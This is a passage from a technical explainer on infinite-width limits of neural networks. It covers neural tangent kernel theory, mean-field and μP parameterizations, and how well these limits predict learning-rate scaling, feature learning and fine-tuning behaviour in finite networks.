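# Infinite-width limits as models of finite neural networks, and how well they predict scaling with width

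## What is an infinite-width limit, and in what sense can it stand in for a real network?

An artificial neural network is a function with many adjustable weights. It computes its output in layers of simple units called neurons, and the number of neurons in a layer is that layer's width. An infinite-width limit describes how the network and its training behave as the width grows without bound. Nobody can build an infinitely wide network, but theorists study it because much simpler equations describe its training, and because a real network with several thousand neurons per layer may behave similarly.

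Whether an infinite-width limit can stand in for a real network is disputed, most sharply for networks trained in the usual way. Work from around 2020 predicted that as these networks got wider, either training would become unstable or the hidden layers would stop adapting to the data. Engineers kept widening their networks and observed neither problem.

### Networks and their training

The plainest layered network is the multilayer perceptron (MLP). With two hidden layers and an input vector ξ, it computes

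h₁ = W₁ξ,  x₁ = φ(h₁),  h₂ = W₂x₁,  x₂ = φ(h₂),  f = W₃x₂.

Each W is a matrix of weights, and φ is a fixed nonlinear function applied to each entry separately. A common choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. The preactivations h₁ and h₂ and the activations x₁ and x₂ are each lists of n numbers, where n is the width. The output f is a list of logits, the network's raw scores for each possible answer.

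Training needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong the scores are. Suppose the logits for three classes are (2, 0, 0) and the first class is the right one. Mean-squared error (MSE) compares the logits with the target (1, 0, 0) and gives 1/3. Cross-entropy (CE) first turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each logit and divides by the total, here giving about (0.79, 0.11, 0.11). It then takes the negative logarithm of the right class's probability, which is about 0.24. If the first logit grows to 200, MSE rises to about 13,200, while CE falls to practically zero. Language models train with CE, but much of the theory assumes MSE.

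Gradient descent computes a gradient for each weight, which is how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate controls the size of this step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes the gradients from a small random batch of examples at each step. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, also divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size. *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (Everett, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) explains why this difference matters for width. An SGD step is the learning rate times the gradient, while an Adam step is roughly the size of the learning rate, whatever the gradient. In an ordinary network, the gradients of the middle layers at the start of training are smaller at larger width, in proportion to one over the square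 root of the width. The same learning rate therefore gives a smaller step in a wider network under SGD but not under Adam, so exponents for the two optimizers are not directly comparable.

A parameterization is a rule for how the starting weights, any fixed multipliers and the learning rates change with width. Most practitioners follow standard parameterization (SP). They draw each starting weight at random, with mean zero and variance equal to a constant (usually 2 for ReLU) divided by the number of inputs to the layer. They use one learning rate for all weights and retune it at each model size. Everett and colleagues use the name for the starting weights alone and sometimes give each kind of layer its own learning rate, so some of their results for "standard parameterization" concern a different training recipe.

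Transformers, the architecture behind language models, are the networks that matter most in practice. A Transformer represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a vector of n numbers, where n is the network's width. An embedding matrix supplies the initial vector, and a stack of blocks then modifies it. Each block contains attention matrices, through which tokens exchange information, and feedforward matrices, which form a small MLP, often with an inner layer of 4n neurons. LayerNorm steps rescale the vector to a standard size and multiply each entry by a trainable number. Finally, a readout matrix turns the vector into one logit for each token in the vocabulary.

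Theorists classify all these weights by which of their dimensions grow with the width n. The embedding is input-like because its number of inputs stays fixed while its number of outputs grows. LayerNorm's trainable parameters are also input-like, since they can be treated as weights on a constant input of 1. Attention and feedforward matrices count as hidden because both their dimensions grow. The readout has a growing number of inputs and a fixed number of outputs.

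Widening a Transformer usually means adding attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer, while keeping each head the same size. Everett and colleagues widened eight-block Transformers this way from 128 to 16,384, increasing the parameter count from 9.9 million to 26.8 billion.

### Why large sums become predictable

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) compares the infinite-width limit with the limit physicists take to derive the ideal gas law. The derivation assumes infinitely many particles, yet the law describes a real, finite amount of gas well because no single molecule matters much. The same is true of a single neuron in a wide layer, because the next layer receives a sum over all n neurons, and sums of many terms behave predictably.

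How fast such a sum grows depends on whether its terms share a sign. If each of n terms is set to +1 or −1 by a separate toss of a fair coin, their variances add up to n, so the total typically lies about √n from zero. For n = 10,000, that is about 100. If the terms all share a sign, the total lies 10,000 from zero.

Most interesting cases lie between these two. If the coin lands on +1 in 55 percent of tosses, the average term is 0.1. At n = 100, the systematic part of the sum is 10 and the random scatter is also about 10, so the bias is easy to miss. At n = 10,000, the systematic part is 1,000 and the scatter is only about 100. Even a weak correlation eventually contributes more to the sum than the random scatter does, provided the correlation does not shrink as n grows.

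Both kinds of sum occur inside a network. Before training, the weights are independent of the data, so each preactivation in a middle layer is a sum of n terms with random signs, which is why SP gives the weights a variance of 1/n. At n = 10,000, a typical weight is about 0.01 and a typical activation is about 1, so the sum is about √10,000 × 0.01 = 1, as it would be at any other width.

A gradient step affects the sum differently, because SGD changes a neuron's incoming weights by a multiple of the activations that passed through them. When similar activations arrive at the next step, the products of weight changes and activations mostly share a sign, so their sum grows like n. To shift the preactivation by 1, each of the 10,000 weights needs to move by only 0.0001, a hundredth of its starting size. An update as large as the starting weights would shift it by 100. This agreement between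 updates and activations is called alignment, and Everett and colleagues calculate that full alignment lowers the largest stable learning rate by a factor of up to √n. Much of the theory's advice on learning rates depends on which sums grow like n and which like √n.

The same regularity makes the limit tractable. An average over n independent neurons fluctuates by about 1/√n, or 1 percent at n = 10,000, and in the limit it does not fluctuate at all. Yang and Hu (2020) build their method on this in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*. At any point in training, the entries of each activation vector in a wide network behave roughly like independent draws from one distribution, so one can track that distribution from step to step instead of the individual neurons.

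There is more than one infinite-width limit. As Simon and colleagues stress, the limit depends on how fast the initial weights shrink as the width n grows. If the final-layer weights have size n^(−1/2), stable training leads to the neural tangent kernel limit, in which the network behaves as a linear model in its weights and its hidden activations barely change. If they have size 1/n and the learning rates are suitable, the network can learn features, meaning that its hidden activations change by an amount that does not shrink with width. The maximal update parameterization (μP) is the best-known parameterization of this second kind.

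### Scaling exponents and how to measure them

A quantity is Θ(n^a) in the width n if, for all large enough n, it lies between two fixed positive multiples of n^a. O means that only the upper bound is claimed, and Ω means the same for the lower bound. The number a is the scaling exponent, and Θ(1) means that the quantity neither grows nor shrinks with width. For vectors, the convention is to use the size of a typical entry, measured by the root mean square. A vector of 10,000 ones has Euclidean length 100, but its typical entry is 1, so it is Θ(1). Constant factors are ignored, so 0.001n and 1,000n are both Θ(n).

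To measure an exponent, one trains networks at several widths and plots the logarithm of the quantity against the logarithm of the width. A power law appears as a straight line whose slope is the exponent. Suppose the best learning rate is 0.01 at width 256 and 0.0025 at width 4,096. The learning rate falls 4-fold as the width grows 16-fold, so the exponent is −1/2. If the exponent were −1, the best learning rate at width 4,096 would be 0.000625.

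The dispute over ordinary training is about these two values. In *On the infinite width limit of neural networks with a standard parameterization*, Sohl-Dickstein, Novak and colleagues (2020) noted that the largest stable learning rate in SP should scale like one over the width, and that the limit's learning rates did not agree closely with those people used on finite networks. In *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling*, Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025) reported that the best learning rates in practice commonly scale with width with an exponent nearer −1/2.

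Such slopes are less exact than they look. Everett and colleagues tried learning rates in steps of a factor of 2^0.25 or 2^0.5 at each width, then fitted a power law to the best rates. With the coarser steps, misjudging the best rate by one step at one end of a 16-fold range of widths changes the slope calculated from the two end widths by 0.125. Estimating the largest stable learning rate also requires a cut-off for instability. In their language-model runs, Haas and colleagues counted a learning rate as unstable if its loss exceeded the best loss at that width by more than 1.

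A more serious problem is that a clean straight line can have the wrong slope. Haas and colleagues trained three-layer MLPs in SP with the same small learning rate at every width. Theory predicted that the effect of the hidden layer's updates would grow like n, but up to width 16,384 it grew only like √n. The predicted exponent appeared once they set the readout weights to zero at the start. With ordinary starting weights, the readout's initial values were still so much larger than its updates that they masked the updates' faster growth. Extrapolating both lines, they estimated that the predicted exponent would take over at a width of about 40 million. The theory may therefore be correct about the infinite-width limit in this case, yet not predict the slope at any width that anyone trains.

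### Three meanings of "a good proxy"

Researchers who call a limit a good proxy for finite networks may be claiming any of three things. The most demanding claim is that the finite network computes nearly the same function as the limit throughout training. To test this, Golikov (2020), in *Dynamically Stable Infinite-Width Limits of Neural Classifiers*, trained a network of width 128 to distinguish two classes of small images from CIFAR-10, and measured at each step how far the logits of several limits were from the network's own. The kernel limit stayed close to the network for only the first 20 steps. A mean-field limit, which allows feature learning, began far off because its initial output is zero, but after step 80 it was closer than the kernel limit. A modified mean-field limit stayed close throughout, and Golikov called this one a good proxy.

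A weaker claim is that the finite network's quantities scale with the predicted exponents. This is mostly what Haas and colleagues show in presenting "the first infinite-width proxy" with a strong correspondence to networks as people actually train them. Their evidence concerns how fast updates, logits and learning rates grow or shrink with width, not the function the network computes. In their limit for SP, the logits grow without bound and the softmax probabilities saturate. That limit would poorly describe the outputs of a language model of width 4,096, though its exponents may still be right.

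The third claim is practical: settings tuned at one width serve at another. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, explain the idea with a toy problem. Choose a number c so as to minimize the average of some bounded function of c(x₁ + … + xₙ), where the x's are independent with mean zero and variance one. The best c keeps changing with n, because the sum keeps growing. Write c = α/√n, however, and the problem settles down as n grows, so that the best α for a moderately large n is nearly the best for any larger one. If that α is 2, then c should be about 0.2 at n = 100 and 0.02 at n = 10,000. The learning rate plays the part of c, and a parameterization supplies the power of n. (In their vocabulary the "proxy model" is the small network that one tunes, not the infinite one.)

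If the finite network followed the limit closely at every learning rate, the other two claims would follow. Those two claims do not imply such close agreement, because two networks can share a best learning rate and still compute quite different functions, and an exponent leaves out the constant in front. The existence of a limit also does not guarantee that settings transfer. SP with a learning rate proportional to 1/n has a well-defined limit, but it is a kernel limit, and *Tensor Programs V* states that the best settings do not carry over there. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) reports that researchers widely observe transfer under μP and similar rules but still lack a proof for general networks.

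### The order of limits

All of this theory takes width to infinity first, while the number of training steps, the depth, the batch size and the dimensions of the data stay fixed. Yang and Hu restrict their results to training times that do not depend on width, and Haas and colleagues assume the same in their proofs.

The order matters because small effects accumulate. Suppose each step pushes some quantity a further 1/n from its limiting value. At n = 10,000, the error is 0.001 after ten steps and 5 after 50,000. For any fixed number of steps, the error vanishes as n grows. Effects that compound grow faster. Yang and Hu discuss a toy model in which a large learning rate drives a network out of the kernel regime after a number of steps that grows like the logarithm of the width, and the natural logarithm of 10,000 is about 9. This is consistent with their theorems, because at infinite width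 the network never leaves that regime.

Real training runs don't follow this order, in which the number of steps stays fixed while the width n goes to infinity. Everett and colleagues trained Transformers for 50,000 steps at widths up to 16,384, and Haas and colleagues trained theirs for 10,681 steps at widths up to 4,096, so even the widest models took more steps than their width. The theory also holds the vocabulary size fixed as n grows past it, but a language model's vocabulary is often much larger than its width. The theorems give no guarantee for such runs, so whether they agree with the limit has to be measured.

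Yang and Hu defended the assumption with evidence that, for a given computing budget, a larger model trained for a shorter time does better. *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (2026) reports that the fixed-data limit describes wide convolutional networks (a kind common in image recognition) well on simple tasks such as CIFAR-10, but overestimates performance when the amount of data is large compared with the size of the model.

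## What does the neural tangent kernel predict, and do real networks behave that way?

The theory of infinitely wide networks began with untrained networks. In his 1995 doctoral thesis, Radford Neal showed that a network with one hidden layer and random weights approaches a Gaussian process as its width n grows. This means that, for a fixed, finite set of inputs, the outputs follow a joint Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution over random draws of the weights. This follows from the central limit theorem, because each output is a sum of n independent contributions, one per neuron. The covariances between outputs then determine the distribution, and they can be calculated from the architecture and the variance of the weights. For example, the outputs for two similar images tend to be high or low together. Later proofs extended the result to deep, convolutional and Transformer networks.

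The neural network Gaussian process (NNGP) kernel, the function that gives these covariances, also describes training in which only the last layer changes and the others keep their random weights. In that case it equals the neural tangent kernel (NTK), as the survey *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022) explains. Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler introduced the NTK in 2018 to describe the training of all layers at once.

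### Deriving the kernel

Take a network with a single output f(x; θ), where θ stands for all its weights and θ₀ for their starting values. As long as the weights stay near the start, a first-order Taylor expansion approximates the network well:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀).

The gradient ∇f lists how fast the output changes with each weight. The approximation is linear in the weights but can still be a complicated function of the input x.

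Now train on N examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) with the squared loss ½ Σᵢ rᵢ², where rᵢ = f(xᵢ) − yᵢ is the error on example i. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the weights move at the rate −Σᵢ rᵢ ∇f(xᵢ). By the chain rule, the output on any input x then changes at the rate

df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) rᵢ,  with K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′).

This K is the neural tangent kernel. It measures how much correcting the network's error on one input changes its output on another. If K is 0.8 between two photos of cats and 0.1 between the first cat and a truck, correcting an error on the first cat changes the output for the second cat eight times as much as it changes the output for the truck.

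The equation holds for any network under gradient flow, whatever its width, provided one recomputes K as the weights change. In the infinite-width limit, K stays constant during training.

### Why the kernel freezes

The simplest case is a network with one hidden layer and an explicit factor of 1/√n in front:

f(x) = (1/√n) Σⱼ aⱼ φ(wⱼ · x).

Suppose each output weight aⱼ starts at +1 or −1. Working out the gradients gives

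K(x, x′) = (1/n) Σⱼ [φ(wⱼ · x) φ(wⱼ · x′) + aⱼ² φ′(wⱼ · x) φ′(wⱼ · x′) (x · x′)].

The kernel is an average over neurons, so before training, a network of width n has a kernel within about 1/√n of its infinite-width value, up to logarithmic factors, as Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi note in *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (2023).

Training barely changes this average. Suppose the network has n = 10,000 neurons and its output has to change by 1. The output's gradient with respect to a typical weight is about 1/√n = 0.01. If each neuron's weights move by 0.01, each neuron changes the output by about 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, and all 10,000 together change it by 1. Each term in the average for K changes by only about 0.01, so K also changes by about 0.01. With a million neurons, K would change by about 0.001.

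A proof has to deal with a circularity in this argument. The kernel stays nearly constant only if the weights move little, the weights move little only if the errors shrink fast, and the errors shrink fast only if the kernel stays nearly constant. Zhu (2026), in *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, resolves this by considering the first moment at which the weights would leave a small region around their starting values. Until that moment the kernel is nearly constant, so the errors decay exponentially, and the weights never leave the region because their total movement is less than the distance to its edge.

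### What training does with a frozen kernel

Once K is constant, the equation for the errors is linear and has the exact solution r(t) = e^(−Kt) r(0). Here r(t) is the vector of errors at time t, and K also denotes the N × N matrix of kernel values between training examples. Each eigenvector of K is a fixed pattern of errors across the examples, and the error along it decays at a rate equal to its eigenvalue. With two training examples, each having kernel value 1 with itself and 0.5 with the other, the eigenvalues are 1.5 and 0.5. The error that both examples share decays as e^(−1.5t), and the difference between their errors decays at a third of that rate.

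If every eigenvalue is positive, the training error goes to zero, even though the loss is not a convex function of the weights of the original network. The final prediction on a new input is

f(x) = f₀(x) + K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ (y − f₀(X)),

where f₀ is the untrained network, X the training inputs and y their labels. This is kernel regression, a standard method that predicts from similarities to the training examples. In the two-example case, suppose the labels are 1 and 0, f₀ is zero, and the new input has kernel values 0.8 and 0.4 with the two examples. The matrix inverse gives them weights of 4/3 and −2/3, and the prediction is 0.8 × 4/3 − 0.4 × 2/3 = 0.8.

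The frozen kernel also determines the maximum stable learning rate. A gradient step of size η multiplies each error component by 1 − ηλ, where λ is that component's eigenvalue, so training diverges if η exceeds 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue, or 1.33 in the example. The factor 1/√n in front of the network keeps the eigenvalues, and therefore this maximum, independent of width. Standard parameterization lacks this factor, so its kernel grows like n and its maximum learning rate falls like 1/n, which is where the exponent −1 for ordinary training comes from.

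A network in the kernel regime is tractable, but it doesn't learn features. It performs linear regression on a fixed list of features, the entries of ∇f(x; θ₀), which the architecture and random starting weights determine before training. Training changes only how the network combines them. In the example with 10,000 neurons, each hidden activation changes by about 0.01, and this change goes to zero as n grows. Such a network can fit its training data perfectly, but it can't turn a random neuron into an edge detector.

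### Laziness depends on the scale of the output

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach argue in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) that this behaviour comes mainly from an implicit choice of scale, not from width itself. They argue that almost any model can train in this "lazy" way if its output starts near zero and is multiplied by a large enough constant.

A model with a single weight shows why. Let f = α(θ² − 1), where θ starts at 1, so the output starts at 0. Training continues until the output is 1, which requires θ² = 1 + 1/α. The tangent kernel is the squared derivative, 4α²θ², so training increases it by a factor of 1 + 1/α. For α = 1 the kernel doubles. For α = 100 it grows by 1 percent, and the linear approximation is nearly exact. When α is large, a small change in the weight produces the required change in output, and f is close to linear over that small change.

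Wide networks in the kernel regime have such a multiplier built in. Their output is a sum over n neurons divided by √n, which equals √n times the neurons' average, so α grows with width. Without the extra √n, the infinite-width limit can learn features. A measurement of whether a network is lazy at a given width therefore applies only to the output scale used.

### Early comparisons with finite networks

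In *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020) trained finite networks on CIFAR-10 with squared loss and a small learning rate, where the theory should apply best, and computed the corresponding infinite-width kernels exactly. A fully connected network of width 2,048 classified 47.8 percent of test images correctly, compared with 58.1 percent for its NTK. For convolutional networks with a plain readout, the figures were 56.7 and 66.6 percent. The finite network did better than the kernel, with 80.3 percent compared with 77.0, when the convolutional network averaged over image positions before the readout.

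Most of the fully connected network's deficit came from the randomness of its starting weights. Averaging the outputs of 64 networks with different starting weights raised accuracy to about 58 percent, level with the kernel. The kernel is therefore a fair description of the average fully connected network, but not of the average pooled convolutional network, which clearly beat the best kernels. Lee and colleagues also found that the NNGP kernel, which corresponds to training only the last layer, usually did better than the NTK, so the frozen NTK evidently does not capture whatever finite networks gain from training their hidden layers.

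Common training practices widened the gap. Learning rates above the kernel's limit would make the linear model diverge, but a real network can recover, and these rates improved the accuracy of some architectures by 1 to 5 percentage points. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, added 1 to 2 points. Combined with early stopping, it gave the plain-readout convolutional networks another 10 to 15 points, enough to overtake their kernels.

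In *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet-20, a 20-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100 for 200 epochs (passes through the data), and measured how far its tangent kernel turned away from its starting value. The kernel changed fast for two or three epochs, then kept changing at a slow, steady rate for the rest of training.

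To test how good the kernel was at each stage of training, they trained the network normally up to some epoch, replaced it with its linear approximation, and trained only the linear model from there. A model linearized after three or four epochs made at most a third as many errors as one linearized at the start. Models linearized after 30 to 90 epochs did as well as full training. Training had therefore adapted the kernel to the data, which cannot happen if the kernel is fixed.

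The theory assumes small learning rates, so Fort and colleagues tested whether the large rates of ordinary training explain the real network's advantage over the linear model. They continued training the real network at the lowest learning rate that still converged within 1,000 epochs. It still beat the linear model when the switch came in the first few epochs, but not when it came later. This is consistent with Golikov's comparison, in which the kernel limit tracked a small network for its first 20 steps, because an epoch of CIFAR-10 usually takes hundreds of steps. The random initial kernel seems to describe the very beginning of training, and a learned kernel the later part at low learning rates, but neither describes the period in between, when much of the learning happens.

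### Do the kernel's practical predictions hold?

A theory that misses details of training can still lead to good practical choices. Wenger and colleagues tested whether the kernel regime does so in three areas where other researchers had relied on it.

Second-order optimization methods, which use the curvature of the loss to take better steps, should work well on a nearly linear network. Earlier theory guarantees fast convergence for one of these methods, natural gradient descent, if the starting kernel matrix has only positive eigenvalues and the network's gradients change little within a certain distance of the starting weights. Wenger and colleagues measured this change on a scale where the guarantee requires a value below 1/2. On a toy problem with 16 data points and one hidden layer, the eigenvalue condition held from a width of about 500, but the gradient measure stayed above 1/2 at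 every width up to 10 million. In this setting, the theory predicts that the change in gradients shrinks only like n^(−1/6), where n is the width, so halving it takes a network 64 times as wide. For a ten-layer WideResNet (a widened convolutional network) on 400 CIFAR-10 images, the measure was many orders of magnitude too large, and it increased with more data.

This result shows only that the existing proof does not cover these networks. The two conditions guarantee fast convergence, but a method may converge fast without them, and the experiment measured the conditions rather than the speed.

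The test of uncertainty was more direct. In a bandit problem, an algorithm repeatedly chooses among several actions and observes the reward only for the action it chose. One popular approach picks the action with the highest value of predicted reward plus γ times the uncertainty of the prediction, so a larger γ means more exploration. NeuralUCB, which takes this approach, has a formula for γ that relies on the kernel regime. Wenger and colleagues ran it on six standard datasets using networks with two hidden layers, at widths of 100 and 1,024. The formula made γ so large that the algorithm explored almost all the time. It finished second to last, ahead of only random choice, and often did no better than random choice. Increasing the width tenfold made no visible difference. A constant γ of 0.01 did best, and NeuralUCB's inventors had also used a constant in their experiments.

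The last test concerned catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier skills when a network trains on a series of tasks. If wide networks are lazy, their weights hardly move, so they should forget less. Wenger and colleagues confirmed this for a two-layer network trained on nine rotated versions of a handwritten-digit dataset. As width grew, forgetting fell and the relative change in the weights approached zero. In WideResNets trained on series of 5 to 20 image tasks, the wider networks also forgot less after five epochs per task, but mainly because they had learned less to begin with. After 50 epochs per task, forgetting no longer fell with width, and the weights still changed a lot even in networks wider than those used in practice.

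The bandit and forgetting results are evidence against using the kernel regime to predict how networks of practical size behave. They do not establish whether much wider networks would behave as the kernel regime predicts, and Wenger and colleagues did not examine other infinite-width limits.

### Widths in proofs and widths in practice

Proofs that gradient descent will fit the training data can require impractically wide networks. In *A Convergence Theory Towards Practical Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks*, Noy, Xu and colleagues (2021) list the widths that earlier proofs required for a network of L layers and N training examples. One required a width of order N²⁴L¹², and the lowest requirement was N⁸L¹². They estimate that even the latter would mean at least 10¹⁷² parameters for a 1,001-layer network trained on ImageNet, a large image collection. They lowered the requirement to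 N²L, using a modified network in which each neuron's on-off pattern stays fixed during training.

In November 2026 Zhu published a fully computer-checked version of the classical argument, written in the proof language Lean. It covers networks with one hidden layer, a smooth activation function such as tanh, squared loss and gradient flow. Zhu starts the neurons in pairs with opposite output weights, so the initial output is exactly zero. Zhu proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the sum of squared errors at time t is at most its initial value times e^(−λ₀t/2). Here λ₀ is a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of the infinite-width kernel and is assumed to be positive.

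The proof requires enormous widths even for tiny datasets. Zhu calculates 2.5 × 10¹⁵ to 5.4 × 10¹⁵ neurons for 16 inputs of dimension 8, and 1.0 × 10¹⁶ to 5.5 × 10¹⁶ for 32 inputs of dimension 16. Nearly all of this comes from the step that keeps the kernel from drifting, where the required width grows like N⁴/λ₀⁴ for N inputs. With N = 16 and λ₀ = 0.05, that ratio is about 10 billion, and the constants in the proof multiply it by about 450,000.

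Showing that the starting kernel is close to its infinite-width value takes far fewer neurons, though still 180 to 270 million for the 16 inputs. Zhu found that a sharper estimate of the randomness would cut the width required for this step about 50-fold, but has not yet included it in the theorem. About 9,000 neurons would be enough if the kernel's error could be as large as 0.3, but the rest of the proof would then fail because 0.3 is several times λ₀.

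These figures are sufficient widths, meaning that the theorem guarantees the result above them but does not apply below them. Only measurement can locate the width at which a network's behaviour changes. On the toy problem of Wenger and colleagues, also with 16 data points, the smallest eigenvalue rose sharply at a width of about 500, whereas Zhu's proof needs hundreds of millions of neurons for much the same property. This comparison is rough because the activation functions and input dimensions differ. Likewise, the fully connected networks of Lee and colleagues correctly classified over 99 percent of a sample of their training images at width 2,048, although N²L is about 6 billion for 45,000 training images and three layers.

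A requirement of 10¹⁵ neurons therefore does not rule out real networks being in the kernel regime. The toy network of Wenger and colleagues approached that regime at widths that fit on one graphics card. The evidence that ordinary image classifiers are outside it comes from observing their kernels and weights change during training.

### Where the kernel remains useful

Defenders of the kernel view now point mostly to fine-tuning, in which a network pretrained on a large body of text adapts to a narrower task. The network already has useful features, so its weights may not need to move far. Malladi and colleagues extended the theory to fine-tuning and proved that language models can show kernel behaviour if the task comes as a meaningful prompt, though in some of their experiments this behaviour did not appear.

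In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) keep fine-tuning in the kernel regime by penalizing distance from the pretrained weights, with penalty strength λ. They prove that after training for time t, this distance is at most a constant times (1 − e^(−λt))/λ. Without the penalty, this bound grows in proportion to t, but with λ = 1 it never exceeds the constant.

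They tested the idea on RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million parameters, using LoRA, a method that freezes the original weight matrices and trains small additions to them. On a test of whether sentences are grammatical, a penalty of λ = 10 reduced the gap between the outputs of the real and linearized models from 1.47 to 1.12, with accuracy almost unchanged at 79.6 percent. On sentiment classification of film reviews, the gap fell from 2.79 to 2.30 and accuracy from 91.6 to 91.2 percent. These improvements are modest, and the trend is less regular than the theory suggests. On the sentiment task, a weak penalty of 0.1 gave a larger gap (3.40) than no penalty.

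Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also used the kernel to predict accuracy before fine-tuning. They computed it from 32 examples and found that tasks with a larger ratio of largest to smallest eigenvalue tended to end with lower accuracy. For Yelp restaurant reviews, this computation took 245 seconds, while fine-tuning took almost 13 hours. The ratio was less useful for choosing which layers to train, because it is not comparable between different kinds of weights.

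Other researchers build on the same approximation. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) derives a fine-tuning method from it and cites experimental evidence that the approximation is accurate in pretrained language models. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) uses kernel theory to analyze which token positions to train on, and checks for lazy behaviour in LLaMA-3-8B.

This evidence supports linearization more than it supports the infinite-width limit. The bound of Rahimi Afzal and colleagues does not depend on width, because the penalty keeps the weights close to their starting point. Their kernel also comes from a network that has already learned its features, as did the late-training kernels of Fort and colleagues. The original theory instead linearizes a network around random weights, and that approximation fails within the first few epochs of ordinary training from scratch.

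## Which infinite-width limit allows a network to learn features?

The kernel limit describes ordinary networks poorly because their features change during training. The first limit that allowed such change applied to networks with a single hidden layer.

### The mean-field limit

The one-hidden-layer network that led to the neural tangent kernel had a factor of 1/√n in front. The mean-field limit uses 1/n instead:

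f(x) = (1/n) Σⱼ aⱼ φ(wⱼ · x).

The output is now an average over neurons, so for it to change by 1, the terms aⱼ φ(wⱼ · x) must change by 1 on average, which is about their initial size. With the factor 1/√n, a much smaller change was enough. The gradients also shrink like 1/n, so the learning rate must grow in proportion to n to move the neurons this far.

*Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023) describes the neurons in this regime as particles, each moving in a way that depends only on its own weights and the average distribution of all the neurons' weights. In *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2018), Mei, Montanari and Nguyen showed that this distribution then evolves under SGD according to a partial differential equation. In *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models* (2018),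 Chizat and Bach proved that if the limiting training process converges, it reaches a global minimum of the loss. They assumed conditions on the activation function and the starting weights, and did not prove that training converges.

The same scaling fails for the middle layers of a deeper network. If the hidden weights also have size 1/n, then at n = 10,000 each hidden preactivation starts at about √10,000 × 0.0001 = 0.01, and it shrinks toward zero as the width grows. Yang and Hu note that such a network stays at its starting point. They classified the possible combinations of scalings because different layers need different ones.

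### Classifying parameterizations by three exponents

For the network with two hidden layers and weight matrices W₁, W₂ and W₃, Yang and Hu write each matrix as W = n^(−a) w, where n is the width, n^(−a) is a fixed multiplier and w holds the trainable weights. The entries of w start with standard deviation n^(−b). The SGD learning rate is η n^(−c), where η does not depend on n, so c = 1 means a learning rate exponent of −1. Each matrix has its own a and b, but all three share c.

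Layers can learn at different speeds even when they share the same c, because each layer's multiplier also affects how fast it learns. If W = 0.1 w, the gradient for w is a tenth of the gradient for W, and each change in w changes W by only a tenth as much. W therefore moves 100 times more slowly than it would with a multiplier of 1. Everett and colleagues instead give each layer its own c.

A parameterization is stable if the activations start at Θ(1) and neither they nor the logits grow with width during training. The starting sizes require

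a₁ + b₁ = 0,  a₂ + b₂ = 1/2,  a₃ + b₃ ≥ 1/2.

In other words, input weights have size 1, hidden weights 1/√n, and readout weights at most 1/√n. What happens during training depends on a number r, defined so that the last hidden activations change by Θ(n^(−r)):

r = min(a₃ + b₃, 2a₃ + c) + c − 1 + min(2a₁ + 1, 2a₂).

Here min(a₃ + b₃, 2a₃ + c) gives the size of the readout weights, which every gradient passes through to reach the earlier layers. The separate c comes from the learning rate, and the −1 comes from a sum of n aligned terms. The final minimum contains the multipliers of the input and hidden layers, with 1 added for the input layer because it has no sum over n terms.

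Stability also requires

r ≥ 0,  2a₃ + c ≥ 1,  a₃ + b₃ + r ≥ 1.

The condition on 2a₃ + c bounds how much the readout's updates change the logits, and the condition on a₃ + b₃ + r bounds how much changes in the hidden layers affect the logits. If both inequalities are strict, the logits do not change in the limit, and Yang and Hu call the parameterization trivial.

| | SP with learning rate ∝ 1/n | NTK parameterization | μP |
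|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier exponents a₁, a₂, a₃ | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | −1/2, 0, 1/2 |
| Initialization exponents b₁, b₂, b₃ | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 |
| Learning rate exponent c | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| r | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Limit | kernel | kernel | feature learning |

Yang and Hu prove that every stable, nontrivial parameterization has a kernel limit if r > 0. If r = 0, the network learns features in the limit, and no fixed kernel describes its training. The proof covers MLPs with tanh or a smooth approximation to ReLU. The result does not extend to linear networks, because one with a single hidden layer can learn features and follow a kernel at the same time if only its first layer trains.

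In every feature-learning limit, the untrained network outputs zero for any input. With r = 0, stability requires a₃ + b₃ ≥ 1, so the readout weights start no larger than 1/n. The output is a sum of n such terms with random signs, so its size is at most 1/√n, which vanishes as n grows.

A more damaging consequence of kernel limits is that pretraining becomes useless. Yang and Hu prove that a network pretrained in such a limit and then given a new readout for another task does no better than one with random weights, even if all its layers continue to train. Language models depend on pretraining, so this is a strong reason to look for a different limit to describe them.

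### Effective and propagating updates

One can derive μP without the full classification by counting how much each layer's output changes. Consider the hidden layer h₂ = W₂x₁. Training changes its weights by ΔW₂ and its incoming activations by Δx₁. Haas and colleagues split the resulting change in the preactivations into two parts:

Δh₂ = ΔW₂ x₁ + W₂⁽⁰⁾ Δx₁,

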